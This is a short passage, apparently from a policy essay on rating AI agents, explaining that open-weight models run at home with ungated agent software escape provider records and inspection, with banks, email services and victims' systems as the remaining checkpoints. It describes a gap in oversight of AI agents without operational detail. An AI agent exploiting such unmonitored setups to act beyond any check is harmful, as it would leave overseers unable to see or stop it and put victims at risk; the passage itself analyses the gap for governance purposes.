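The ratings rely on evidence from commercial providers, so they don't cover models on private hardware. A person can download an open-weight model, run it at home and write agent software with no gate. No provider or cloud company then has records that an inspector could request, and the authorities may not know that the agent exists. The agent still needs a bank to move money and an email service to reach most people, so those companies can refuse its requests. But if it writes malicious software on its owner's computer, the first gate to check its actions may be on the victim's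 system.
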